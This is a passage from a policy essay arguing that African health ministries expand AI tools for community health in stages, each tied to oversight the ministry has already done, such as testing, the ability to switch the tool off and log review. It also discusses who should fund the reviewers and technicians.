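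Other organisations want governments to lead and fund work on data, standards and governance before they scale up AI for community health. Living Goods, which supports community health workers, and the aid organisation CARE called for this at a meeting during the World Health Assembly in May 2026. *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that participants blamed isolated pilots on poor data, systems that can't exchange it, and incomplete rules. The evaluations of earlier digital projects mostly support their explanation.

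Getting everything ready first has no obvious end. The continental data framework won't reach the African Union until 2027, and national laws will take longer. Meanwhile, nurses with smartphones can ask a public chatbot about a patient, and some probably do. The ministry has no log of those conversations and can't switch the chatbot off.

A ministry could instead tie each expansion to oversight work it has already done. It might allow the tool in ten clinics once the tool has passed its first 300 test cases and a technician has switched it off without the integrator's help. Fifty clinics could follow after the full test, and a whole region after reviewers have read the logs for six months and the ministry has handled one change of model. Each expansion has to depend on something the ministry has done, because a signed monitoring plan is too easy to produce.

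Delay does the least harm when a programme is small, which favours this approach. If a three-month test holds back only the first 50 clinics, the same calculation gives about 690 treatment failures instead of 13,800. A fault found at that stage also reaches a twentieth as many patients. The ministry can do much of the later testing while the integrator is still connecting clinics, so that testing need not delay them.

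This approach has problems too. The first clinics will probably be those with good internet and experienced staff, so the most remote patients, who may have the most to gain, will get the tool last. Including a few remote clinics in the first group would help, and would also make the test more informative. A harder problem is the pressure on officials not to delay expansion. Horizon1000 aims to reach its 1,000 clinics by 2028, and an official who holds up an expansion in 2027 will be opposing a donor, a lab and perhaps her own minister. Agreeing the steps with all of them before the first clinic starts would make a delay easier.

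### Can rich countries do any better?

It would be unfair to deny a Rwandan nurse a tool because her ministry can't fully audit the model behind it. Rich countries can't do that either, and even METR, with its better access, reached only limited conclusions.

This is a good reason not to make a complete audit a condition of use, but a weaker reason to skip the ordinary clinical testing that the minimum team could do. Patients in rich countries also have more protection when a test misses something, because they can more easily see another doctor or sue in the country where the supplier holds its assets.

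The American government can exercise its power over labs without a complete audit. Its order to restrict Fable 5 rested on one group's findings. No African ministry can give a lab such an order, but a ministry can similarly restrict a tool in its own clinics if it has kept the power to switch the tool off and has the staff to notice when that is needed.

### Who pays the overseers?

Donors would be the obvious source of money for all this, but many of the relevant projects share one donor, the Gates Foundation. It co-sponsors Horizon1000, paid for the Kenyan trial and the Rwandan language study, and has pledged money to the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. Rwanda's health ministry expects the foundation to support the expansion of the Health Intelligence Centre, and DIA Global Forum names it among the funders of the continental medicines list. An official who wanted a second opinion on a Gates-funded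 tool might struggle to find an expert in the region whom the foundation had never paid.

There is little evidence that this money has distorted results, and the Kenyan trial's researchers published a disappointing result. Donors can still influence what gets studied, for instance by paying for trials of new tools but not for the routine monthly reviews that follow. The better documented danger is that the money stops, as it did for data teams in 2025.

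A ministry should therefore use its own budget to pay the people who can stop the tool. The safety lead and the engineer would cost about $81,000 a year, including pensions, office and travel. Foreign health aid is falling, so the ministry will have to weigh even that sum against nurses' wages. Donors could pay for the reviewers, the shared test cases and the regional evaluations, through a fund that commits the money several years ahead and gives donors no say over hiring or publication. Four national teams would cost about $1.6 million over two years, or a little over 3% of Horizon1000's $50 million. If reviewers earned the rate the Rwandan researchers paid, the share would be about 7%.

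The other possibility is to charge the suppliers. Drug companies commonly pay regulators a fee to assess their products, and an integrator could pay one for each test and each change of model. The fee would have to be the same whether the tool passed or failed. If grants fund the integrator, the money would still come from a donor, but the integrator would owe the ministry the fee by law, so a donor that disliked a result could not withdraw it.
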